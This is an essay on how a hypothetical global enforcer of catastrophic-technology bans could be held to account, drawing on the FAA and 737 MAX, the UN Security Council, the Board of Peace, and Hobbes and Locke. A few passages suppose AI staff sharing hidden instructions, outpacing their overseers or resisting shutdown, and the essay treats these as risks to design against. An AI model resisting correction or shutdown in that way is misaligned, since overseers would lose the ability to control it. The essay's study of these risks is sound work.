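# Holding a single global enforcer to account: capture, corruption, correction and removal

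## What a single enforcer is, and what holding it to account requires

A single enforcer is a proposed institution with sole authority to enforce a short list of prohibitions worldwide, and the force to do so. No such body exists. The idea recurs in writing about advanced AI, engineered diseases and other technologies that could cause mass harm, where some authors doubt that a treaty relying on each state's good faith could stop everyone. It raises a severe form of an old problem in political theory, because a body strong enough to stop any state from breaking a rule can also break rules itself, with no equal to restrain it.

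### The singleton and the narrow mandate

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world government would be a singleton, as would a sufficiently powerful machine, and a moral code shared by every culture might also qualify. One of his examples, a machine that upholds a few background conditions such as basic security and otherwise goes almost unnoticed, is close to the single enforcer.

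A single enforcer has a narrow mandate that lets it act only on matters listed in its charter, whereas a world government could legislate on schools, wages or marriage. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets out conditions for maintaining this boundary when an AI system holds the authority. The authority must keep to a specified domain, and national and local governments must retain all other powers. Human institutions must be able to suspend, replace or dissolve it, and it must lapse unless they renew it periodically. Rost intends these conditions to exclude world government but doubts that the exclusion would hold.

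Human staff would not remove that doubt. A narrow mandate limits the enforcer's authority but not its capabilities. To enforce even one prohibition against a major military power, a body needs enough force to defeat that power, and it could use the same force just as well to collect taxes or move borders. The single enforcer is therefore designed to have something close to the first of Bostrom's powers, and it could also exercise the second unless something other than the wording of its charter prevents it.

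The case for running this risk is partly arithmetic, because some harms need only one defector. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 190 states has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of breaking a ban on a catastrophic weapon. The chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85 per cent. If 180 of those states comply perfectly and ten never sign, there is still a violation roughly one year in ten. Getting the total under 1 per cent a year would mean holding every state's risk to about one in 19,000, which a rule with gaps cannot do. Bostrom adds that arms races are costly even when they end without a war, and that a world of many independent powers may be unable to stop them. The argument covers only harms that a single violator can cause. Where damage builds up slowly from many contributors, a few violators matter little and penalties can come later, so the reasoning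 that favours a monopoly on enforcement also favours limiting it to a short list of harms.

### What it means to hold a body to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever judges the actor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need only be possible, and Bovens counts informal ones such as a ruined reputation. Publishing documents is not enough, because nobody in particular has to read them or respond. Consulting people beforehand is not accountability either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

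The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe to fly, illustrates all three parts. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee then investigated for 18 months.

To obtain disclosure, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure sent 12 letters demanding records and received some 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, according to its report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA refused to hand over a copy of its unfinished review of the flight-control software at the centre of the inquiry, and let committee staff read it only by remote access.

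Justification came through five hearings and two dozen interviews. When staff asked the FAA's head of aviation safety whether he had discussed the aircraft with Boeing between the two crashes, he said he could not recall doing so. The agency said he had communicated with Boeing regularly in that period, on a variety of safety topics. Emails obtained from Boeing gave staff evidence that did not depend on his memory. They showed that he had scheduled a call about the first crash for 25 January 2019, though staff could not establish whether it took place.

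The sanction came in December 2020, when a new law made the FAA change how it certifies large aircraft and how it delegates that work to private companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The committee could not have imposed this by itself. Bovens allows for one body to expose a failure and another to punish it, as when an auditor exposes waste and a parliament imposes the penalty.

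*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2004) distinguishes accountability, such as impeachment, which always works after the fact, from checks and balances, such as a presidential veto, which stop an act by requiring someone else's consent. Fear of later sanctions can deter an enforcer, but one that wrongly destroys a laboratory or a city cannot undo the damage, so its designer needs checks as well.

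Much of the theory describes these relationships using the terms "principal", for the party that delegates a task, and "agent", for the party that carries it out and may have other aims. Congress is the FAA's principal, but a court that rules against the FAA is not, so Bovens prefers the wider word "forum". Grant and Keohane ask whether power-holders should answer to those who entrusted them with power or to those whom their actions affect. In a democracy the two groups largely overlap. Under a single enforcer they diverge, because governments delegate the power but the people subject to inspections and force may have had no say in choosing those governments.

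### The outside supports that fall away

The FAA became accountable through pressure from outside institutions as well as its own rules. A sole enforcer would lack several of those institutions.

| Outside support | An ordinary regulator such as the FAA | A single enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges can rule against it, and a stronger government stands behind the ruling | A court exists only if the charter creates one, and no stronger body stands behind it |
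| Rivals | Other countries' regulators can reach a different verdict and act on it | None |
| Voters | They elect the legislature that writes its law and votes its budget | They reach it only through their governments, and many people cannot vote freely |
| Moving away | People and firms can go to another jurisdiction | Nowhere lies outside its authority |

The grounding of the 737 MAX shows the value of having more than one regulator. By 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, aviation authorities in ten countries, including China, Britain and Australia, had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The foreign regulators could act without his permission, so their passengers' safety did not depend on his judgment.

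Bostrom makes the same point about whole societies. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors or face intervention by them. Its people may emigrate, and a better-run neighbour may inspire a revolution. A singleton that turns bad faces none of these pressures. A narrow mandate would partly make up for their absence, because 190 states would still exist, with their own newspapers, scientists and courts, and could watch the enforcer and protest, although nobody could leave its jurisdiction.

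Grant and Keohane offer the best ground for optimism. They describe seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics: hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal, legal, market, peer and reputational. Bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are among the most constrained, although critics call them unaccountable, because states supervise them closely and fund them. Designers could build the enforcer as an ordinary international organisation with the same supervisors and funders. But a single enforcer would have to be able to coerce its funders by force of arms, which neither the Bank nor the Fund can do. It would also have no peers to put pressure on it, and its reputation would restrain it less, because a bad name hurts most when others can respond by refusing to cooperate. Grant and Keohane also note that the main restraint on power in Europe's classical state system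 was the balance of power, in which states resisted any one of them that grew too strong. That was coercion rather than accountability, but it worked as a last resort, and creating a single enforcer deliberately removes it.

### Capture, corruption and drift

An enforcer can go wrong in ways that call for different remedies. Capture means that a faction or an insider gains steady control over how the enforcer uses its powers. In the 737 MAX case, for example, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House committee report quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and called the pattern regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the regulations, but a captured regulator can still follow its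 own procedures.

Corruption occurs when the enforcer's staff use its powers for private gain. Edith Cresson, a former member of the European Commission, went before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism and corruption. Bovens cites her case partly because the publicity badly damaged her career, apart from any penalty.

Drift is a gradual departure from the mandate that happens without anyone seizing control. Grant and Keohane point to the World Bank, whose founders meant it mainly to help with postwar reconstruction, private foreign investment and trade. Its articles mention the development of poorer countries only in a subordinate clause, yet by 2003 the Bank described poverty reduction as the overarching goal of all its work. Many people would call that an improvement. Drift is hard to stop partly because each step can look reasonable and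 there is no culprit. A widening purpose is more dangerous in an armed enforcer than in a lender.

### Why good behaviour is not enough

Suppose that for fifty years no faction controls an enforcer, its staff take no bribes and it keeps to its charter. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which traces its idea of liberty to ancient Rome, would still see something wrong.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that a person is dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if that agent never does. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to, so the worker speaks freely only with the employer's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives an example closer to world politics, in which an empire rules a colony without its consent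 but, through benign neglect, hardly ever interferes. If the colony wins independence and its new government passes more laws than the empire did, an account of freedom as mere non-interference implies that the colonists have become less free. Republicans find that absurd, and they think the mistake is counting acts of interference instead of asking who could interfere.

Critics reply that domination is just an obscure name for insecurity, and that people who can be confident nobody will interfere have lost nothing. Republican theorists answer that people can gain that confidence from a kinder master or from a master with less power over them, and that only the second changes the relationship. A designer can use this answer without settling the philosophical dispute, because directors retire and councils change, and safety that depends on the character of the current staff lasts only as long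 as they stay.

Republicans disagree about what would make such power acceptable. On a procedural view, power is not dominating if rules that everyone knows control it reliably, even when circumstances change. On a democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A narrow charter might pass the procedural test if something can make the enforcer obey it, but it would fail the democratic test if the people under inspection had no share in controlling the enforcer.

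Pettit divides the state's potential for domination into corralling power (keeping people in), discriminatory power (treating like cases differently) and discretionary power (choosing the laws at will). He proposes a constitutional right to leave as a defence against corralling power. That right is useless when one enforcer covers the whole planet, so the other defences matter more: uniform rules, independent judges, public control over who holds office, and room to contest decisions in courts and in the streets. He also proposes that those who lose under a decision should have good reason to regard it as tough luck and not as the product of officials' hostility. A state whose facilities the enforcer has shut down could fairly ask for the same assurance.

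### The model enforcer and the tasks of design

The model enforcer and its figures are invented. A treaty among 190 member states creates a 15-seat council that decides by 9 votes. An inspectorate looks for violations, and an enforcement arm acts on the council's orders. The charter's only prohibition is on building a specified technology of mass harm. The member states are the principals, the council is their agent, and the inspectorate and enforcement arm are the council's agents. At each step, the agent's aims can diverge from its principal's.

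Nine governments, fewer than 5 per cent of the members, can order force anywhere on Earth, and seven can prevent it by withholding their votes. A faction therefore needs two fewer seats to protect a violator than to attack an innocent state.

This body's staff could be people or mostly AI systems. Human inspectors can take bribes, but they can also refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. If copies of one AI system filled every post, they would all share any flaw or secret instruction. Rost argues that systems far more capable than their overseers would weaken disclosure, justification and sanction together. Staffing also affects how long mistakes last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a global government's constitution could survive for an extremely long time, because no states would compete with it and AI would help entrench it. An AI-staffed enforcer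 would have a narrower remit, but it too would have no rival to displace it.

Whoever designs the model enforcer has nine tasks. The first comes first because every other safeguard needs someone with the standing to invoke it.

1. Decide who has the last word over the enforcer, given that every overseer seems to need an overseer in turn.
2. Keep outside factions from capturing the council or the staff.
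3. Keep the people who run the enforcer from misusing it.
4. Divide its powers, so that no single office can find a violation, judge it and punish it.
5. Let outsiders check its decisions, its software and its commitments.
6. Oversee AI staff that may be more capable than their overseers.
7. Give states and individuals a remedy, since they cannot leave.
8. Write limits and expiry dates into the charter.
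9. Make sure that outsiders can correct the enforcer, pause it or shut it down, even when it resists.

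## The nearest precedent: who has been able to check the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council is the closest thing to a single enforcer that states have built. Its fifteen member governments, deciding by nine votes, can give binding orders to nearly every country and authorise war. The model enforcer has the same number of seats and the same majority, but it has no permanent members with a veto, and it has its own troops, which the Council has never had.

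### What the Charter gives the Council

The Council's powers come from the 1945 United Nations Charter. Member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, agree that it acts on their behalf (Article 24), and agree to carry out its decisions (Article 25). The Council itself determines whether a threat to the peace exists (Article 39), and can then order sanctions (Article 41) or military action (Article 42). If an order conflicts with a state's duties under another treaty, its duties under the Charter prevail (Article 103).

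A decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes, including those of the permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain while the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council turns to sanctions or force, so a government can vote to punish its own opponent.

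The Charter legally requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. In Article 25, members promise to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Lawyers dispute whether those words let a state ignore a decision that breaches the Charter. If they do, each state can decide for itself whether the Council has exceeded its limits; otherwise someone else has to apply those limits.

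The International Court of Justice in The Hague, the UN's main court, is the obvious candidate to check the Council, but only states can be parties to its cases, so nobody can sue the Council there. The Council and the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, may ask the Court for an advisory opinion, but an individual state may not. The Assembly receives the Council's annual reports. Article 12 of the UN Charter bars it from making recommendations on a dispute the Council is handling, although this restriction has loosened in practice. Changing any of these rules requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council.

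Article 43 of the UN Charter provides for agreements under which members would make forces available to the Council on its call. States never concluded any, so the Council has to find volunteers each time it needs troops, which has restrained it more than most of its legal limits have.

### What judges did when the question reached them

The question first reached the International Court of Justice through a dispute about money. The Soviet Union, France and some others refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo that they thought unlawful. In 1961 the General Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which all members must share. *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) contains the classic statement of the Council's position. The judges observed that national legal systems often have some procedure for testing whether an official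 act is valid, but the UN has none. The drafters of the Charter had rejected proposals to give the Court the final say on the Charter's meaning. Each organ therefore "must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction".

The judges also presumed that a UN action is within the organization's powers when the UN can justify it as serving one of its stated purposes. They disclaimed any general power of review, but they examined the purposes of the two operations and upheld the costs by nine votes to five, according to the International Court of Justice. The Soviet Union and France still did not pay. Under Article 19, a member two years in arrears loses its vote in the Assembly. The Assembly avoided applying the rule by holding almost no votes in its 1964 session, and then let the matter drop.

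The next case concerned South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa governed under a mandate, a form of supervised trusteeship created by the League of Nations. The Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966, the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal in 1970, and the Council then asked the Court what the legal consequences were. South Africa and France objected that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), the International Court of Justice wrote that it "undoubtedly" has no power of judicial review over UN organs, but said in the same paragraph that it would consider the objections, and it went on to reject each of them. The Court also read the Council's powers generously, finding that Council decisions can be binding even when made outside the Charter's chapter on enforcement, and that they bind states that voted against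 them.

The judges held that any mandate can be terminated for serious breach, even if its text does not say so, and that this does not require the wrongdoer's consent. They were answering the suggestion that the mandate could have ended only with South Africa's cooperation. Any designer of an enforcer would want this principle, but nothing like it applies to the permanent members, because Article 108 requires their consent to any amendment that would remove them. Despite the opinion, South Africa held the territory until 1990, more than 23 years after the Assembly voted to end the mandate.

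Libya came closest to challenging the Council directly. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people, and the United States and Britain later demanded that Libya surrender two suspects. In March 1992 Libya sued both governments, arguing that the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft, allowed it to try the men itself. Three days after the hearings on interim protection closed, the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions, with the United States and Britain both voting. On 14 April 1992 the Court refused protection by 11 votes to 5. It held provisionally that, under Article 103, Libya's duty to obey the Council prevailed over the Montreal Convention, but it left the resolution's final legal effect open. In 1998 the Court ruled that the case could proceed, but the parties withdrew it in 2003 after a settlement,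 so the Court never decided the resolution's legal effect.

The fourth case is the only one in which a court claimed the power to review the Council's decision. In 1993 the Council had created a criminal tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia, and its first defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. The trial judges declined to consider the argument. On 2 October 1995 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber decided by four votes to one that it could consider it, because a court must be able to settle whether it has jurisdiction. It held that the Council is subject to the law, but that creating a tribunal was a lawful measure under Article 41. The judges' own jobs depended on the answer, which weakens the case as a model of independence. Still, Tadić got a reasoned answer on the merits, because the Council had put him in front of judges who had to know whether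 they could try him. A state with a grievance but no pending case cannot get a ruling this way.

### Harm without a defendant

Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the UN the immunities it needs to do its work, and a 1946 convention makes it immune from lawsuits unless it agrees to be sued. The same convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims. People harmed by operations the Council had ordered have twice tested this arrangement on a large scale.

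In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, downstream of a camp for UN peacekeepers from Nepal. By official counts it killed nearly 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the victims' claims, saying that this would involve reviewing political and policy matters. The UN never set up the claims commission promised in its agreement with Haiti. Victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN forfeits its immunity if it offers no other way to pursue claims. A federal court dismissed the case, and in August 2016 the appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Georges v. United Nations*, ruling that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it had met its obligation to provide a way to settle claims.

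Public embarrassment achieved more than the lawsuit. That summer Philip Alston, a human rights expert appointed by the UN, condemned the refusal in a report that the press obtained. The UN acknowledged that it had played a part in the outbreak, and on 1 December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians for not having done enough about the epidemic. He did not accept legal liability, but he proposed a programme of about $400 million for victims and sanitation, funded by voluntary contributions. In 2020 a group of UN human rights experts estimated that about 5 per cent of that sum had been raised.

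The second test came from Bosnia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which the Council had declared a safe area and a Dutch battalion was guarding for the UN, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. An association of survivors sued both the UN and the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the survivors' complaint the next year. The claim against the Netherlands continued, and in 2019 the Supreme Court found the state liable for 10 per cent of the losses suffered by the families of some 350 men whom Dutch soldiers had sent out of their compound. The percentage was the judges' estimate of the chance that the men would have survived if the soldiers had let them stay, which an appeal court had put at 30 per cent.

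So some families did recover something from a state that had lent troops, through that state's own courts. The Dutch government had also resigned in 2002 after an official inquiry into the massacre. Both consequences fell on a contributing state with courts and voters, but a body that recruits its own soldiers has no contributing state to hold responsible. If the model enforcer's arm wrecked a city by mistake, its victims would be in the same position as the Haitians.

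### Elected members, debates and plain refusal

The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's members for two-year terms. Since a decision needs nine votes, the permanent five must win over at least four of the ten, and any seven elected members can block a resolution. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft resolution authorising war on Iraq. They could not find nine votes for it, and France had said it would veto it. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. Elected members can also propose resolutions themselves. In March 2024 the ten jointly drafted one demanding a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan, and the Council adopted it by 14 votes with the United States abstaining. The United States called it non-binding, and the fighting continued. Elected members are also open to inducement, since aid to a country tends to rise while it holds a seat.

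On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution proposed by Liechtenstein that requires it to meet within ten working days of any veto and debate the situation concerned. The state that cast the veto has priority on the speakers' list, and the Assembly invites the Council to send a special report. In Bovens' terms, the rule provides a forum and an explanation but no consequences, because the Assembly cannot reverse a veto.

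Four years on, it is hard to name a veto that the rule prevented. The United States vetoed six drafts on the Gaza war between October 2023 and September 2025. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Assembly held the debate that the rule requires, but the panel still closed at the end of April. Eleven states later set up their own monitoring team outside the UN, which replaced some of the panel's work. Governments have had to defend their vetoes in front of the whole Assembly, which some diplomats value, and staying silent has become more awkward, but any of the five permanent members can still block a draft.

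Refusal to comply has a better record. By 1998 the sanctions on Libya had lasted six years, and the United States and Britain had long insisted on a trial in their own courts. That June the Organisation of African Unity, which then represented nearly all African states, resolved that its members would stop observing the flight ban from September unless the two governments accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August they agreed to one in the Netherlands, before Scottish judges, and Libya handed over the suspects the following April. Mediators were also involved, so the threat was probably not the only cause. But the two governments changed their position weeks before African states were due to stop observing the ban, and no court had ordered them to. European judges had a comparable effect in the *Kadi* case by refusing to let the EU enforce a sanctions listing without a fair hearing.

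### The Board of Peace

The Council's newest large delegation of power has fewer checks than most earlier ones. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025), adopted on 17 November, endorsed an American plan to end the war in Gaza and welcomed a new body, the Board of Peace, as the territory's transitional administration. It also authorised the Board and cooperating states to set up an International Stabilization Force, which may use "all necessary measures" under a command acceptable to the Board. The funding comes from voluntary contributions, so the General Assembly's control of the UN budget does not apply.

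Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) records that several of those in favour had doubts. Slovenia wanted clear terms of reference for the Board, and Pakistan complained that its suggestions had been left out of the text. China called the text vague on the structure of both the Board and the force. Members let it through because, many said, they should not reject a good text for being imperfect.

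The Board's internal rules came later and from a different source, a charter sent with invitations to dozens of world leaders in January 2026 and published in *Full text* (Magid, 2026). The charter names Donald Trump as chairman, separately from his role as US representative, and does not tie the chairmanship to the American presidency. The table shows who controls what.

| Matter | Who decides | Who can stop it |
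|---|---|---|
| Joining | The chairman, by invitation | Nobody |
| Staying beyond three years | The chairman, unless the state paid over $1 billion in the first year | Nobody |
| Expelling a member | The chairman | Two thirds of the members |
| Ordinary decisions | A majority of members voting | The chairman |
| Choosing and dismissing the executive board | The chairman | Nobody |
| The meaning of the charter | The chairman | Nobody |
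| Replacing the chairman | The chairman, by resigning, or a unanimous executive board, for incapacity only | Any one member of that board |
| Amending the charter | Two thirds of the members, or all of them for the main chapters | The chairman |
| Dissolving the Board | The chairman, or automatically at the end of each odd-numbered year unless he renews it | Nobody |

The chairman also names his own successor. A member state can leave at once by written notice, and the Board has no jurisdiction on its territory without its consent, but neither protection helps the people of Gaza. The Board of Peace's *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026) lists 28 members, among them Israel but no Palestinian authority. Palestinians run the committee meant to handle Gaza's daily administration, but the Board supervises it. Grant and Keohane described this gap between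 those who delegate power and those who live under it.

JURIST's *Trump's Board of Peace* (2026) points out that the charter's purposes extend well beyond Gaza, the only place the Council's authorisation covers, and that most of the charter's provisions have no counterpart in the resolution. Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026) reports that when the White House launched the Board in January, it published neither the charter nor a list of the states that had signed it.

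Outside review consists mainly of a report that the Board itself writes for the Council every six months. The American ambassador passed the first one to the Council in May 2026. It names Hamas's refusal to disarm as the main obstacle, but it also acknowledges that the ceasefire was being violated almost daily, with civilians killed, and that the Palestinian committee had not been able to enter the areas Hamas controls. In *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (The Global, 2026), Janelle Diller argues that the resolution has few safeguards or monitoring measures and leaves it uncertain who would answer for harm. She concludes that states acting within the Board, and the UN itself, may be legally responsible. The Haiti and Srebrenica cases suggest that claimants would do better to pursue the states.

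In late July 2026 Trump announced an agreement on disarming Hamas, but Israel rejected the plan, according to Anzalone's *Board of Peace Chief Blasts Israel For Ignoring Gaza Truce* (2026), on the advocacy site Antiwar.com. On 26 August Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's High Representative for Gaza, told the Council that Israeli strikes were preserving the conditions that had led to the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel is a member of the Board, so his criticism is some evidence that having to report in public can make officials more candid. On 17 November the Board warned the Council that the ceasefire could collapse without swift action, according to Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026). When the Council met on 30 November, a year after the resolution, armed groups had not handed over any weapons and the stabilisation force had not deployed, according to Bastión's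 *Resolución 2803, un año* (2026).

The chairman has few formal restraints, but the Board has depended on governments that would not send troops into a war and on two armed parties that would not cooperate. This has limited it far more than any reviewer has. The Council's authorisation expires on 31 December 2027, and until then the United States can veto any attempt to withdraw it. Extending it beyond that date would need a new resolution, which any permanent member, including Russia or China, could veto.

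### What changed conduct, and whether the veto counts

The checks that changed anyone's behaviour did so by taking something away. Two states withheld money, and the Assembly gave up trying to collect it. When African governments prepared to stop obeying the Council, its leading powers accepted a trial they had previously refused. The force for Gaza does not exist because states have not sent troops. Judges influenced the Dutch state because they could order it to pay. Publicity got Haitians an apology and a small part of the promised money. The advisory opinions, the debates after vetoes, the misgivings of elected members and the Board's reports have left a valuable record but led to very little else.

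That is discouraging for the model enforcer, because the effective checks on the Council all relied on its need for other people's soldiers, money and compliance. An enforcer with its own enforcement arm would depend on others much less, and that arm is the feature its supporters want most.

Defenders of the Council reply that this list omits the strongest check, the veto, which stops the Council from acting against the vital interests of any of five major powers. Whatever its drawbacks, the veto has kept the Council from becoming one bloc's weapon against another, and it is a real check in Grant and Keohane's terms because it works before the Council acts. The great powers would not have joined without it in 1945, and they might well refuse to join a single enforcer without something similar.

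The reply is right about overreach against the five permanent members. But the veto does little for other states, because it protects them only if a permanent member is willing to use it on their behalf. Libya had no such protection, and the resolution on Gaza's future passed with two abstentions. The veto can also keep existing measures in place, because ending a sanction with no expiry date requires a new resolution, which any of the five can block.

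The harm is greater for an enforcer with a single prohibition, because a member that can veto enforcement can break the rule. At the illustrative risk used earlier of 1 per cent per state per year, five exempt states would create a 4.9 per cent chance of a violation each year, even if every other state complied. Over twenty years the chance would be about 63 per cent, which is high enough to defeat the purpose of having the enforcer.

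A veto would do less damage if it applied only to renewing the enforcer's powers, as it will for Gaza at the end of 2027, and not to each act of enforcement. The designer would then have to choose carefully which parts of the arrangement expire. Russia was able to end the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea with a veto because the monitors' mandate had to be renewed every year, while the sanctions themselves had no end date.

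## Who checks the checkers, and how the chain can end

If the drafters of the UN Charter had given the International Court of Justice the final say on its meaning, they would have had to decide who corrects the Court. This is the guardian regress, a chain of overseers with no obvious end. Its slogan, "Who will guard the guards?", comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who was mocking husbands who set guards over their wives. The problem arises as soon as someone designs the model enforcer, because someone has to decide what falls under the single prohibition in its charter.

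### Hobbes's case for an unlimited ruler

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the civil war of the 1640s, used the regress in *Leviathan* (1651) to argue that only a government with unlimited authority can be stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* and Curran's *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects* (2019) both set out his argument.

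1. Suppose that a ruler's authority has limits.
2. Sooner or later the ruler does something that some people think exceeds the limits, and other people disagree.
3. If the ruler settles the question, the limits do not bind. If all the subjects settle it for themselves, they split into factions, and the government stalls or a civil war begins.
4. So somebody else must settle it, with the power to punish a ruler who loses.
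5. That judge now has the last word over the ruler, and is therefore the real sovereign, meaning the supreme authority in the state.
6. If the judge's authority also has limits, the same question arises about the judge, and then about the judge's judge.
7. A chain of judges with no end never produces a final decision. Either the state falls apart, or some person or assembly at the end of the chain has unlimited authority.

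Hobbes wrote that putting a judge above the sovereign is "to make a new Soveraign; and again for the same reason a third". Although he did not expect unlimited rulers to be kind, he thought almost any government was better than civil war. He also thought limits on government lead to civil war because people fight over where the limits lie.

Suppose the model enforcer's charter provides a court of nine judges, and its council orders the enforcement arm to destroy a plant that the owner says makes vaccines. If the court can only advise, the council judges its own limits. If its rulings bind, any five judges can protect a weapons programme, and the designer has to find someone to restrain the judges.

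But the argument that whoever judges the sovereign becomes sovereign is weaker than it looks. A court that can cancel an order when somebody challenges it has the final say on that order, but it cannot launch an attack, raise money or choose its own cases. Hobbes would answer that the powers of government depend on one another, since a law regulates nobody's conduct unless someone interprets and enforces it. He would add that bodies holding separate shares of power can paralyse each other or fight. He has a point about a single enforcer. If the council orders the arm to strike and the court orders it to stand down, the arm's officers have the final say because they choose which order to obey.

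Hobbes's chain ends less firmly than he wanted, because even a ruler with no judge above him depends on the private judgment of his subjects, which Hobbes had meant to remove from politics. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, and in his account the subject decides when protection has failed. Subjects also keep certain rights whatever they have promised. Curran reports that a subject may refuse a command to kill himself, to go without food or medicine, or to incriminate himself under interrogation. One bishop of the time called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism", and the philosopher Jean Hampton, whom Curran quotes, read a whole chapter of it as an explanation of when it is prudent for subjects to go back on the contract that created the sovereign.

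### Locke's objection

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that an unlimited ruler defeats the purpose of government, which is to give people a common judge for their disputes. Until they have one, they remain in the "state of nature", the condition of people without a government. An absolute ruler has no judge above him, so his subjects are still in the state of nature with respect to him. They are also worse off than before, because they have disarmed themselves and armed him. Locke compared them to people so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but "think it Safety, to be devoured by Lions".

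He also argued that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men, because the commander's will is no better than anyone else's but his force is 100,000 times greater.

Locke's comparison holds only while a single person can do limited harm, and the case for a single enforcer starts from the great harm that one violator can cause. His argument still allows for an enforcer, but the harm that the enforcer prevents has to outweigh the danger it poses, a danger that Hobbes hardly considered.

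Later in the *Second Treatise*, Locke asked who should judge whether rulers have betrayed their trust. He answered that the people should, just as anyone who appoints a trustee can dismiss him. This does not add another link to Hobbes's chain, because Locke did not treat the people as an office within the government. He wrote that their supreme power "can never take place till the Government be dissolved", and that if ruler and people disagree, there is "no Judge on Earth". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* suggests that Locke may have been defending political rather than strictly legal limits on the sovereign. On this reading, he accepted that the system contains no final judge but denied that this leaves the ruler unlimited, because a ruler who goes too far will meet resistance.

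Hobbes had already objected that a dispute without a judge ends up being settled by force again. Locke replied that people put up with serious mistakes and many bad laws, and rise only after a long series of abuses that all point the same way. If so, the right to resist will seldom cause disorder, but people will also tend to use it late. Locke wrote that telling people they may act once they are in chains is "rather Mockery than Relief", so they must have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. This matters more for a single enforcer than for a king, because a complete monopoly of force may be impossible to resist, so whoever has the final say needs to be able to act early.

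### Ending the chain in rules and habits

Hobbes's argument assumes that if the chain ends, it ends in a person or an assembly. The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin assumed the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded all law as the command of a sovereign and thought the idea of a limited sovereign incoherent. In the twentieth century, H. L. A. Hart based law on rules instead of a sovereign's commands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that, on Hart's view, every developed legal system has rules about rules, including a "rule of recognition" that sets the criteria for valid law. This rule exists because officials use it and expect one another to use it, so nobody has to command it.

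Hampton's answer to Hobbes is similar, but it concerns power more than law. *Hobbes's social contract*, a chapter of her 1986 book on Hobbes, opens with David Hume's example of two men who row a boat together without promising each other anything. Each pulls his oar because the other does. A ruler's power can rest on the same kind of convention. It consists of the obedience of soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, each of whom has a reason to obey as long as enough others do, and no one else has to make them obey.

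This ending of the chain held in one American case and failed in another. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. Although he commanded the armed forces and the Court had none, he complied, since he could expect Congress and many of his own officials to abandon him if he refused. He resigned about two weeks later. In 1832 the same Court had ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Jackson did not enforce it, and in 1838 federal troops drove the Cherokee out. The Court had the last word on the law in both cases, but the cases differed in whether the people with power to act on its ruling did so.

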